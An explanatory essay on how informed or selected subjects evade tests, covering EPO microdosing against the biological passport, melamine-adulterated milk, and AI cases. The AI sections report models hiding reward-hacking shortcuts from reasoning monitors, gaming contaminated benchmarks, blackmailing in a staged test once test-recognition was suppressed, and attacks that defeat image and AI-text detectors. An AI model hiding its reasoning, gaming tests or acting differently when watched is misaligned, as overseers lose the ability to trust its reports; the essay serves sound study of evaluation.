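A large dose of EPO produces a burst of young cells, which lowers the score. After the athlete stops, haemoglobin stays high while the body makes few new cells, so the score rises. The passport is therefore good at catching abrupt changes, and athletes who know this have a reason to avoid them. Gradual changes also help the athlete because his own results help to set the limits, so with frequent sampling the limits can drift with his blood.

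Ashenden and colleagues gave ten healthy men who did regular endurance training small, frequent doses for up to 12 weeks. They started low and used blood results to decide how far to raise the dose, as an athlete with access to a private laboratory could. They also had the official passport software, which researchers can get by writing to the World Anti-Doping Agency. The software flagged none of the ten during treatment, and the only abnormal value in the study came from a man who had not yet received the drug.

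A separate measurement, in which the subjects breathed a little carbon monoxide, showed that their total mass of haemoglobin had risen by about 10%. Two bags of transfused blood would add roughly the same amount. With so few subjects, the rise was not statistically significant. In *Altitude and Erythropoietin*, a review of 43 studies, Saugy, Schmoutz and Botrè (2022) report increases of 18% and 20% in two studies that used larger doses. If the figures are comparable, the subjects gave up about half of the possible gain by staying under the limits. But Saugy and colleagues also cite evidence that a 5% increase is enough to improve performance, so a 10% rise would still be well worth having.

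#### How much the result proves

Because the sample is small, a result of zero out of ten is statistically compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 26%. The sampling schedule also made evasion easier. Ashenden and colleagues included only one blood sample a month in their analysis, partly to imitate the 8 to 12 tests a year that professional cyclists then faced. They took no samples after the injections ended, when the OFF-score is most revealing, and acknowledged that the software would probably have flagged their subjects in the following weeks.

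Saugy and colleagues make the same criticism and add that the software called a result abnormal only beyond the 99.9th percentile, a stricter threshold than the usual 99th. Two subjects had sequences of results at the 99.88th and 99.87th percentiles, so a 99% threshold would have flagged at least two of the ten, but it would also have flagged about ten times as many clean athletes.

The most favourable evidence for the passport comes from *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* (Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues, 2019), a randomised trial with 48 trained cyclists. Half received EPO every week for eight weeks and half received a placebo. Two passport specialists then judged the profiles without knowing who had received what. Each picked out 21 of the 23 treated cyclists with complete profiles (91%). One specialist wrongly suspected one of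 the 24 cyclists on placebo, and the other suspected none. The 91% includes profiles that the specialists called merely suspicious. They rated only 14 and 15 of the 23 as positive (61% and 65%).

The two studies differ in several ways. Heuberger and colleagues took samples about every two weeks, continued for four weeks after the last injection, and had people read the profiles as well as computing limits. They built their own version of the passport in a spreadsheet because they did not have access to the official software. Most importantly for the argument about informed evaders, they chose doses to raise haemoglobin by 10 to 15%, and nobody in the trial was trying to avoid detection. The 9% miss rate therefore describes athletes who dope without regard to the passport. Heuberger and colleagues warn that smaller doses and less well-timed samples could lower the detection rate in practice.

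The results of a placebo-controlled study of both kinds of dosing fall in between. In *EPO and the athlete biological passport* (2022), 12 recreational athletes first took normal doses and later very small ones. The passport gave an atypical result for 49% of the samples from the first phase and the weeks after it, and for 24% of those from the second. The lower figure may still overstate the passport's sensitivity to very small doses, because some abnormal values in the second phase could have been after-effects of the first. Both figures are also per sample, and an athlete who gives several samples has several chances of getting caught. Saugy and colleagues found six studies that reported the passport's sensitivity, with figures ranging from 0 to 94%, so a single detection rate for the passport would mean very little.

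#### Testing for the drug as well

Small doses that leave the blood profile looking normal still put the drug into the body. In *Detection of recombinant EPO in blood and urine samples with EPO WGA*, three direct tests detected between 75% and 100% of samples taken 18 hours after a very small dose. But in the trial by Heuberger and colleagues, the main urine test detected nearly every treated cyclist three to six days after an injection and none after about two weeks. The passport covers a longer period but can detect doping only if the blood visibly changes. Someone who takes tiny doses to protect his profile has to keep taking them, and each dose is another chance for a direct test to detect the drug.

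That combination works only if testers use both. In 2009 professional cycling's passport programme collected 6,165 blood samples outside competition, but laboratories tested only 2,165 accompanying urine samples for EPO. Ashenden and colleagues concluded that urine testing would remain crucial, and perhaps the only remedy, against small doses. But they guessed that the urine tests of the time would have caught at most a quarter of their own subjects two days after an injection. Researchers are also looking for markers that respond to small doses. *mRNA biomarkers sensitive and specific to micro-dose erythropoietin treatment at sea level* reports 92% sensitivity for a method that measures the activity of certain genes in dried blood spots.

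We don't know how many athletes use small doses to get past the passport. Ashenden and colleagues mention admissions by several athletes, and Cyclingnews' *Are micro-dosing riders poking holes in biological passport?* reports that the anti-doping expert Robin Parisotto saw patterns suggesting it in some riders' profiles. It is hard to estimate the number from official test results. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* (Chlebowska, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) reports 149 positive results from about 67,000 tests for EPO and related drugs in 2024, or 0.2%. It also cites estimates from blood values that 15 to 18% of athletes at two international athletics competitions, in 2011 and 2013, had used blood doping. The years, sports and methods of doping differ, so we cannot treat the gap between these percentages as a miss rate.

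The passport has nevertheless caught people. Krumm, Botrè and colleagues (2022), in *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport*, count more than 180 rule violations since its introduction and think it has also deterred doping. Athletes who take smaller doses to avoid a flag give up some of their advantage, which helps their competitors even if no laboratory detects the doping.

### Supplying the signal without the property: melamine in milk

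Chinese dairies bought milk from dealers and collecting stations, and tested it for protein because watered milk contains less. The standard method, which dates from 1883, estimates protein from nitrogen. A chemist breaks the sample down in acid, measures the nitrogen, and multiplies by a fixed factor, 6.38 for milk. This works well as long as nearly all the nitrogen in the sample comes from protein.

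Melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics, is about two-thirds nitrogen by weight, so the method counts a gram of it as more than four grams of protein. Dealers who had watered their milk could add melamine and get a normal protein reading. They only had to know that the laboratory measured nitrogen, a fact found in any food chemistry textbook. Unlike the athletes, they did not need to know a threshold precisely or keep any change small. The trick was also public, since US authorities had found melamine in pet food ingredients from China in 2007.

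Hospital doctors saw the consequences when babies who had drunk infant formula developed kidney stones. Sanlu, one of the largest producers, had received complaints since December 2007, and its own tests confirmed melamine at the beginning of August 2008. The public learned of it only in September, after Sanlu's part-owner Fonterra alerted the New Zealand government, which informed Beijing. Inspectors then tested formula from 109 producers and found melamine in the products of 22. By the end of the year, the Chinese health ministry had counted about 294,000 affected infants and attributed six deaths to the contamination.

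The test measured the nitrogen correctly, but the protocol had no control for nitrogen from sources other than protein. China responded by setting limits for melamine, including 1 milligram per kilogram for infant formula, and laboratories now test for melamine directly. That stops dealers from using melamine but not other nitrogen-rich chemicals. A broader remedy is to separate the proteins from smaller molecules and measure only the nitrogen in the proteins, although cheap protein from another source would still pass. In 2010 China also lowered the minimum protein content of raw milk from 2.95% to 2.8%, which made it easier for honest farmers with low-protein milk to pass without adding anything.

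### The premises and the measurements that exposed the evaders

Each case illustrates one premise of the argument for evasion particularly well.

| Case | Premise | What exposed the evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Melamine | The verdict depends on a signal, not on the property itself | Sick infants, then chemical tests for melamine |
| Polygraph | The evader can change the signal while keeping the property | Experiments in which researchers assigned the guilt |
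| EPO | Knowing the protocol shows which change is enough | Trends in blood data, admissions and experiments |
| Volkswagen | The protocol does not change before the test | Exhaust measurements on the road |

The remaining premise, that evading a test is less of a burden than being caught, applies to all four cases, but the burden differed. The athletes gave up part of the benefit, and the polygraph subjects had to train. The milk dealers had to buy a cheap powder, while Volkswagen had to write software and accept a risk that it badly underestimated.

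An independent measurement exposed Volkswagen. In the milk scandal, chemical tests identified the cause and extent of the contamination, but only after children had fallen ill. In the EPO experiment, the carbon monoxide measurement revealed extra haemoglobin that the passport had missed, but it was used to check that the drug worked and was not part of the anti-doping protocol. No comparable measurement has exposed trained examinees in real polygraph tests.

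The road test of Volkswagen's cars measured the same gases as the laboratory test, but it caught the evasion because the software did not treat the road conditions as a test. A second test can therefore catch an evader without measuring something different. Repeating the nitrogen test on the milk, however, would have produced the same wrong result in any laboratory and at any time.

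## Evasion that nobody intends, produced by training and selection

Volkswagen's engineers and the milk dealers meant to deceive, but a test can also fail without anyone intending it, when some process keeps whatever passes the test and discards the rest.

Suppose 100 honey producers dilute their honey with syrup. Ninety use an ordinary syrup, which the inspectorate's laboratory flags 84% of the time. The other ten happen to use a syrup that affects the score less, which the laboratory flags only 16% of the time. In the first year the test misses 23% of the diluters. The flagged producers lose their licences, and newcomers take their place, copying the recipes of diluters still in business. The test then misses 41% of the diluters in the second year, 67% in the third and 80% in the fourth, although nobody has studied the inspectorate's protocol or noticed that the two syrups score differently.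 The number of flags has fallen from 77 a year to 20, so the inspectorate may think that dilution is disappearing.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Developers train language models by a similar process. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the training procedure makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some attempts score well by taking a shortcut that doesn't accomplish the task, which developers call reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer and often mention the shortcut there, so a monitor that reads the reasoning can detect it.

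Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. The run was small, and Google did not use it to produce Argon or any other released model. During the run, wording associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

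The 61% fall is in vocabulary and does not directly measure behaviour. The model left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start and 36.4% at the end, so a monitor that relied on open mentions would miss at least those shares. If the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start, and shortcuts increased by the same 26% as suspicious features, it would take 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would rise from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would fall only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would wrongly conclude that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

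The wording was informative at first because the shortcut produced it as a by-product, and training neither rewarded nor punished the wording itself. Once the penalty covered the wording, an attempt could avoid the penalty either by doing the task properly or by leaving out the words. Leaving out the words kept the reward for the shortcut. Spence's employer could rely on education because less productive workers found it harder to get, but an attempt that used the shortcut could leave out the words without difficulty.

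Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. The wording stayed roughly constant in that run, so ordinary training probably does not explain the fall, although this is only one comparison and the main run was small. The signal also kept some value, since the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

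OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already reported that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and made it less visible. Excluding the reasoning from the penalty may not prevent this, because *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training a model only to produce safe-looking answers can make its reasoning look safe too.

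Shortcuts are not inevitable, however. In December 2026, TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported that the security company Gray Swan had tested how often models take shortcuts in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and above 10% for several other companies' models. A low rate might show only that a model had adapted to the test, though, if its developer had trained it on very similar scenarios.

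### Answers in the training data

A model can also pass a test because its training data contained the answers. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, is a set of 500 programming problems from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed. It has to write a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. The score is meant to show how well a model can repair software, but the projects and their original fixes are public, and developers train their models on large amounts of public code.

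OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. GPT-5 was given the answers, so in the cases of strong contamination another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. In one case, Google's model did so when given only the problem's ID.

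Prior exposure was especially valuable because many of the tests were faulty. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem statement never mentioned, so they rejected correct fixes that used another name. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. A model that remembers the original fix can pass such tests, which are very hard to pass using only the problem statement.

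The 59.4% is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model without prior exposure could solve none of them, it could score at most about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months, which would have left little room for improvement without exposure. OpenAI concluded that gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It did not estimate how many points exposure added to any model's score, so we can't correct the old scores.

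The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of the problems contain errors, which is lower than OpenAI's audit implies. When Epoch AI runs the benchmark, it blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix. This stops a model from looking up the fix during the test, but the model may still know it from training.

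OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which the three models had memorized much less of. Using less familiar problems reduced contamination but did not make the tests reliable, since OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

This kind of evasion takes no extra effort. The honey producer had to develop a treatment and Volkswagen had to write software, but a developer that trains a model on public code gets the benchmark's answers along with the rest of the data and has to work to remove them.

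### The gaming problem for tests of sentience

Tests of sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain or pleasure, face a harder version of the same problem. Scientists look for behavioural signs of sentience in animals, such as tending a wound or accepting a worse shelter to escape electric shocks. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch argue that such signs are much weaker evidence in a language model. Its training text is full of people describing their feelings and behaving as people with feelings do. The model learns to continue such text convincingly, so it will reproduce the signs whether or not it feels anything. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem, although the model need not intend to deceive anyone.

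A sign is evidence of sentience only if sentient beings show it more often than others do. Suppose 80% of animals that feel pain show a sign, and 20% of animals that do not feel pain also show it. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that an animal feels pain should raise that to 80% on seeing the sign. But if 99% of sentient language models and 98% of non-sentient ones would show a sign, someone who started at 50% should stay at almost exactly 50% after seeing it. The gaming problem is therefore not evidence that language models lack feelings. It also makes their denials uninformative, because developers can train a model to deny having feelings as easily as to claim them.

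A tester can write new problems for a coding benchmark, but new signs of feeling are much harder to think of, because people have already written about most of the signs they would recognise. There are also no good controls. The honey laboratory has a jar known to be pure, but nobody has a language model known to be sentient or known not to be.

Another philosopher, Susan Schneider, worked with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner to develop a test of whether a machine readily grasps ideas that come easily to beings with inner experience, such as a mind leaving its body or surviving death. Testers would first have to isolate the machine from the internet and from what people have written about consciousness, so that if it arrived at such ideas, it could not simply have copied them.

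This restriction excludes language models, which owe most of their abilities to human writing. Developers could try to filter the training text, but feelings come up in novels, medical advice and ordinary conversation, and a model trained without any mention of them might not understand the test's questions. Schneider intends the test only as a sufficient condition, so failing it would not show that a machine, or a dog, has no feelings. The restriction makes sense within those limits, but it leaves open whether language models, the systems people most often ask about, have feelings. Andrews and Birch would rather examine a system's computation than its behaviour, looking for features that training on text would not simply copy. That requires a theory of which features matter, and researchers disagree about it.

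### Telling leakage, selection and strategy apart

Leakage occurs when the test's answers, or the behaviour it is meant to detect, get into the material the subject learns from. Selection occurs when training or competition favours whatever passes. Strategy requires the subject, or whoever designed it, to recognise the test and behave differently because of it, as Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to do. All three can produce the same clean verdict, so we cannot tell from the verdict alone which one is responsible.

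An examiner can test for leakage by writing new problems of equal difficulty after the model's training has ended. If the model did well because it remembered answers, its score should drop on the new problems. Getting a model to recite old answers, as OpenAI did, proves that the model was exposed to them but doesn't show how much the exposure helped.

To detect selection, an examiner needs to compare earlier and later versions of the same model, and also needs a matched run in which the test had no influence on the reward. If selection is responsible, the signal should weaken as training against the test continues but stay steady in the matched run. The wording in Google's two runs fits that pattern.

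To test for strategy, the examiner has to keep the task the same and change only whether the subject takes it for a test. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку* describes a July 2026 study in which Anthropic did something close to this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario. When the researchers suppressed internal patterns that corresponded to "fake" and "invented", the model blackmailed in some of the trials, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the set-up. An experiment like this needs its own control, such as suppressing unrelated patterns, because any interference inside a model might disturb its behaviour.

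Models with little control over their written reasoning would have trouble deliberately leaving shortcuts out of it, so selection is the likelier explanation when their reasoning changes in training. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a study that gave more than 13 models instructions about their written reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word. Their success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and most were below 10%. The argument for selection is weaker for Google's run, because Gemini models generally control their reasoning better than OpenAI's do (Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

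What a model writes about being tested is poor evidence, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it and can suspect one where there is none. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes audits in which Anthropic translated a model's internal activity into English. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations showed signs of test recognition more than 5% of the time, while the model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned a test. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an OpenAI study found that six models voiced suspicion of being tested in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes it analysed from real use of a coding tool.

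More than one process can shape a single answer. One SWE-bench Verified problem required a parameter that the problem statement did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from its training roughly which software version had introduced the parameter, which is leakage. But its reasoning also included the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The model had taken the tests into account, so finding leakage did not rule out strategy.

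## How machine-learning detectors fare against informed opponents

Researchers usually measure a detector's accuracy on a test set, a fixed collection of examples whose true labels they know. As with the honey test, the miss rate measured this way may not hold for informed evaders, who look for an example the detector gets wrong and can then keep using it.

Let *m*(*x*) be 1 if the detector passes a case *x* as clean and 0 if it flags it. A test set estimates the average of *m*(*x*) over many real cases. Against an informed evader, the figure that matters is the average of

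max *m*(*x*′),

where *x*′ ranges over all the versions of *x* that the evader would accept. Suppose a detector catches 99 of 100 manipulated images, but each of the 99 has a slightly different version that it would pass. The first figure is then 1% and the second is 100%, and nothing in the test set reveals the difference.

Adaptive evaluation tries to estimate how well a detector performs against an opponent who knows how it works. Researchers study the detector and design an attack specifically against it. A successful attack shows that evasion is possible, but a failed one may mean either that the detector is strong or that the attack was weak.

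### Detectors of manipulated images

An image-recognition network assigns a label to a picture, such as which handwritten digit it shows. Changes that a person would barely notice can cause the network to assign the wrong label. Researchers call pictures changed in this way adversarial examples, and by 2017 seven papers had proposed ten methods of detecting them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested all ten against attackers with different amounts of knowledge.

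One of the detectors caught 98.5% of manipulated digits when the attacker did not know about it. An attacker with a full copy of the detector succeeded every time in finding images that fooled both it and the network. The average alteration had to be only about 10% larger, rising from 2.05 to 2.26. On small colour photographs, the detector performed poorly even against an unaware attacker. To catch 70% of manipulated images, it also had to flag 40% of ordinary ones.

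The other nine detectors also failed. Of the ten, five gave no extra protection against an informed attacker, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. The detectors relied on real differences between ordinary and manipulated images, but those differences came from the attack methods of the time. A new attack could still manipulate an image without producing the signal a detector measured.

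Designers responded by attacking their own defences before publishing them. Almost none did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then examined thirteen recent defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Some of these defences detected manipulated images, while others tried to label them correctly. The researchers evaded all thirteen using only known techniques. Many of the designers had tested their defence with an attack that had worked on an earlier one, without adapting it. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported a similar result for twelve published defences of language models.

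Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that had passed peer review at a leading conference and that each illustrated a different idea, not ones that were easy to break, and they reported every defence they had selected. Some of the thirteen failed in similar ways, however, so they are not thirteen independent pieces of evidence. Adversarial training, which means training a network on manipulated images, still resists attack in practice, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). But it works poorly for large models, does not carry over to other kinds of attack and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

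The record therefore gives good reason to doubt a new defence whose only evidence is a test set or an attack by its own designers, though it doesn't prove that every defence will fail. The attacks also took skill. Tramèr and colleagues had to fit each one to its target by hand, and no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. Only the first attacker faced this extra work, however, because the team published its code.

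### What a certified guarantee covers

A mathematical proof can sometimes show that a detector is safe within limits, which a failed attack can't do. Such a proof, called a certified guarantee, establishes that the verdict on a particular input will stay the same under every alteration below a stated size.

One common method is randomized smoothing. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would get that label, no alteration smaller than

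σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can change the verdict. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the limit is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with black as 0 and white as 1. The guarantee covers turning one black pixel white (size 1) but not two (size 1.41). The alterations that beat the digit detector averaged 2.26, well beyond the guarantee's limit.

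A certified defence guarantees its result for any change to an image below a set limit, even against an attacker who knows everything about the system. Testing alone could not establish such a guarantee. But an attacker who knows the limit can exceed it. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues that did this without disproving the guarantee. The altered images lay outside the certified distance but still looked natural, because people judge similarity differently from the formula that measures distance.

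A guarantee also applies to incorrect verdicts. If the detector has already passed a manipulated image as clean, the proof shows only that the changes it covers won't alter that verdict.

With text, a guarantee might cover the replacement of up to five words in an essay. It would not cover a paraphrase, which replaces many more, or a completely new essay written by a language model, which does not alter an existing text. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness against the attacks that deployed systems face.

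### A limit on detecting machine-written text

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived a limit on how well any possible detector of machine-written text can perform, based on a measure of how much human and machine text differ.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of machine texts caught against the share of human texts flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it, or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

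The total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the shares of machine text and human text that fall into any one set of texts. Suppose human texts are 50% plain, 30% mixed and 20% ornate, while machine texts are 40% plain, 30% mixed and 30% ornate. The largest gap is 10 percentage points, for ornate texts, so TV is 0.1. TV is 0 if the two sources produce each text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

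The limit is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

With TV = 0.1, this gives an AUROC of at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, so even the best detector is only a little better than guessing. In the example, the best detector ranks ornate texts as most suspicious and plain ones as least, and its AUROC is 0.565.

By the definition of TV, the share of machine texts flagged at any threshold can exceed the share of human texts flagged, which is the false alarm rate, by at most TV. Applying this limit along the whole curve gives the formula. The limit is more severe for a tester who needs few false alarms. With TV at 0.1 and a false alarm rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 11% of machine texts. Catching 90% at the same false alarm rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

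The theorem doesn't establish how large TV is in practice. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as language models improve, and support this with two small experiments. In one, larger networks learned artificial three-word sequences more exactly. In the other, text from larger versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, was closer to human web text. To make the second calculation possible, the researchers sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups. Sorting can only hide differences, so their figures understate the true distance and don't establish how it changes as models improve.

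#### More text helps the detector

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a tester often has more than one text. If the texts are independent and come from the same source, the total variation distance between human-written and machine-written collections grows with every text and approaches 1. The number of texts needed for reliable detection grows roughly with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single text. In the example with plain and ornate texts, the best detector's AUROC rises from 0.565 with one text to about 0.90 with 50 and 0.96 with 100.

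This is a good reply for someone investigating a social media account with hundreds of posts, but a teacher may have only one essay, whose sentences are not independent of each other. A longer text still helps in that case. Shill and Nandi (2026) found in *Attacking Only Half the Data* that one open detector caught 72% of machine texts at full length but only 32% when they cut the texts to 50 words, with false alarms staying at about 1%.

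Neither result gives the evader or the tester a general advantage. An evader who reduces the total variation distance from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the tester collect about four times as many texts, but collecting more texts still helps unless the distance is exactly zero.

### Text that nobody has disguised

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (August 2025) compared three commercial detectors and an older open one on 1,992 human passages, including news, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels, and on matching passages from four language models. They set each detector's threshold on the same passages they used to score it, which gave every detector its best chance.

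The commercial detectors did well. Pangram flagged less than 1% of human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of machine passages from any model. GPTZero missed up to 7% and Originality.ai up to 5%. The open detector flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre, which is too many for its results to justify accusing anyone of using AI.

More recent results are similar. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully machine-written documents and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. One of the researchers works for Pangram. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model from Google, did equally well when simply asked to judge who had written the text, and flagged one human document.

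These figures bear on the assumption behind the theoretical limit. A detector can catch 97% of machine texts with almost no false alarms only if TV is at least about 0.97 for those texts. Language models have become far more capable since 2023, yet their ordinary prose is still easy to recognise. This is likely because developers train them to be useful assistants rather than to write the way people do, but an evader can aim for human-like writing.

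### Text in disguise

In 2026, Epoch AI tested a simple way to disguise machine-written text. It showed three language models five passages by a particular author and asked them to write a new one in the same style. It then asked the same models for passages on the same topics with a short, plain request. The 495 human passages were written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists.

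| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain request: missed | Imitated stories: missed | Imitated blog posts: missed | Imitated scientific passages: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 2% | 6% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 5% | 19% | 29% |

Scientists may write more uniformly than novelists, which would give a detector fewer distinguishing features to use, but the experiment did not test that explanation. Pangram also missed more of the scientific passages written by Gemini (16 of 33) than of those written by Claude (4 of 33). Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" authorship as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%.

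Nobody in this experiment revised the text in response to the detectors' results. The models had only read some examples of human writing, so an evader who also tested the text on a detector could presumably do better.

#### Rewriting

An evader can also have software rewrite a finished text. Sadasivan and colleagues passed machine-written news articles through an automatic paraphraser up to five times. The AUROC of detectors that rely on word probabilities fell from 0.965 to 0.252, so they usually ranked machine text as more human than human text. Human raters scored 70% of the paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5 for preserving the content.

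Ordinary paraphrasing now seems less effective at evading detection. Shill and Nandi applied one pass of a paraphraser from the 2023 experiments and tested nine open detectors. The best detector caught 74% of the original texts and 68% of the paraphrases, apparently because the paraphraser leaves recognisable patterns of its own. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut that detector's detection rate to 30%. Shill and Nandi also cite a rewriting model that its developers trained to evade detection. On average, detectors caught 0.1% of the texts it rewrote.

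Most earlier experiments lacked a control because they altered only the machine texts and compared them with unaltered human ones. Shill and Nandi also altered the human texts in the same way. Some detectors seemed almost perfect after one kind of alteration, which a reader cannot see on the page, because they were reacting to the alteration itself. One of them flagged 98% of altered human texts at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Cleaning the text first removed this problem, but no cleaning could undo synonym substitutions.

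Students and authors can pay for rewriting services. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote or newly composed abstracts for 642 published articles, and a commercial tool then rewrote the results. Pangram 3.2 missed 14% to 19% of these abstracts before the commercial tool rewrote them and about 97% to 98% afterwards. GPTZero's miss rate rose from around 40% to 96%.

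In the same experiment, Pangram flagged 64% of abstracts from older articles and 80% from recent ones when the model had only polished the author's own text. Many institutions would allow that kind of help. A writer who openly uses AI for polishing may therefore face more suspicion than one who has AI write everything and then pays to have it disguised.

#### What the disguise costs

Karr and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten abstracts were still correct. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, did so for 11 commercial rewriting tools. Twenty of their source texts contained a number, a name or words in quotation marks. The tools changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of those texts, depending on the tool. Many of the changes were to quoted phrases that nobody had spoken, but the range was still 11% to 58% for numbers and names alone.

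Altered details are a real drawback of evasion for a scientist or journalist, because someone has to check the text again or risk publishing an error, but they hardly matter to a seller of fake product reviews. It is also unclear whether better evasion requires altering more details. Wang and colleagues found only a weak and statistically uncertain relation between a tool's success at evasion and the details it preserved. The tool with the second-best evasion score was also among the three that altered details in the fewest texts.

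### Detectors that keep changing

Commercial detectors change over time, so results against one version may not apply to the next. In its model card, Pangram (2026) describes version 3.3, released in May, as better at detecting both rewritten text and text from the newest language models. The company retired version 3.3.2 at the end of September, and by November researchers were testing version 4.1.

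Some evidence suggests that these updates work. *IdeaLens* (2026) compares detectors on seven collections that contain both ordinary machine text and disguised versions. On average, Pangram 4's detection rate was 4.9 percentage points lower on the disguised text than on the ordinary text, while EditLens-3B's was 42.6 points lower. The rewriting tool that had defeated Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero ranked last of 11 tools in Wang and colleagues' October 2026 results. Seven commercial detectors gave its output an average probability of 0.13 of being human. The texts and settings differed from those in the earlier test, so retraining may not explain all of the change. An evader could also have switched to the best tool that month, which scored 0.96.

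Switching to a new language model may be enough to evade a detector. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, then trained detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites by the version it was trained on. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions, but only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Those two versions had changed most in vocabulary, and nobody had designed them to evade a detector.

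Retraining on the new version solves that problem but creates another, because people still use the old models. Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 specialised detectors together, which caught nearly everything but flagged 12% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all the versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's. Pangram 3.3.2 flagged even fewer human abstracts, one in 5,000, but missed between 6.5% and 80% of the rewrites, depending on the model. These rewrites began as human abstracts, which helps explain why the miss rates are so much higher than for fully machine-written documents.

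Pangram says that several of its internal models can detect rewritten text almost perfectly but raise more false alarms than it is willing to accept. Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off with Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between stated options. Jev was much better than four open detectors at recognising rewritten text, but at its natural threshold of 0.5 it also classified 24% of human originals as machine-written.

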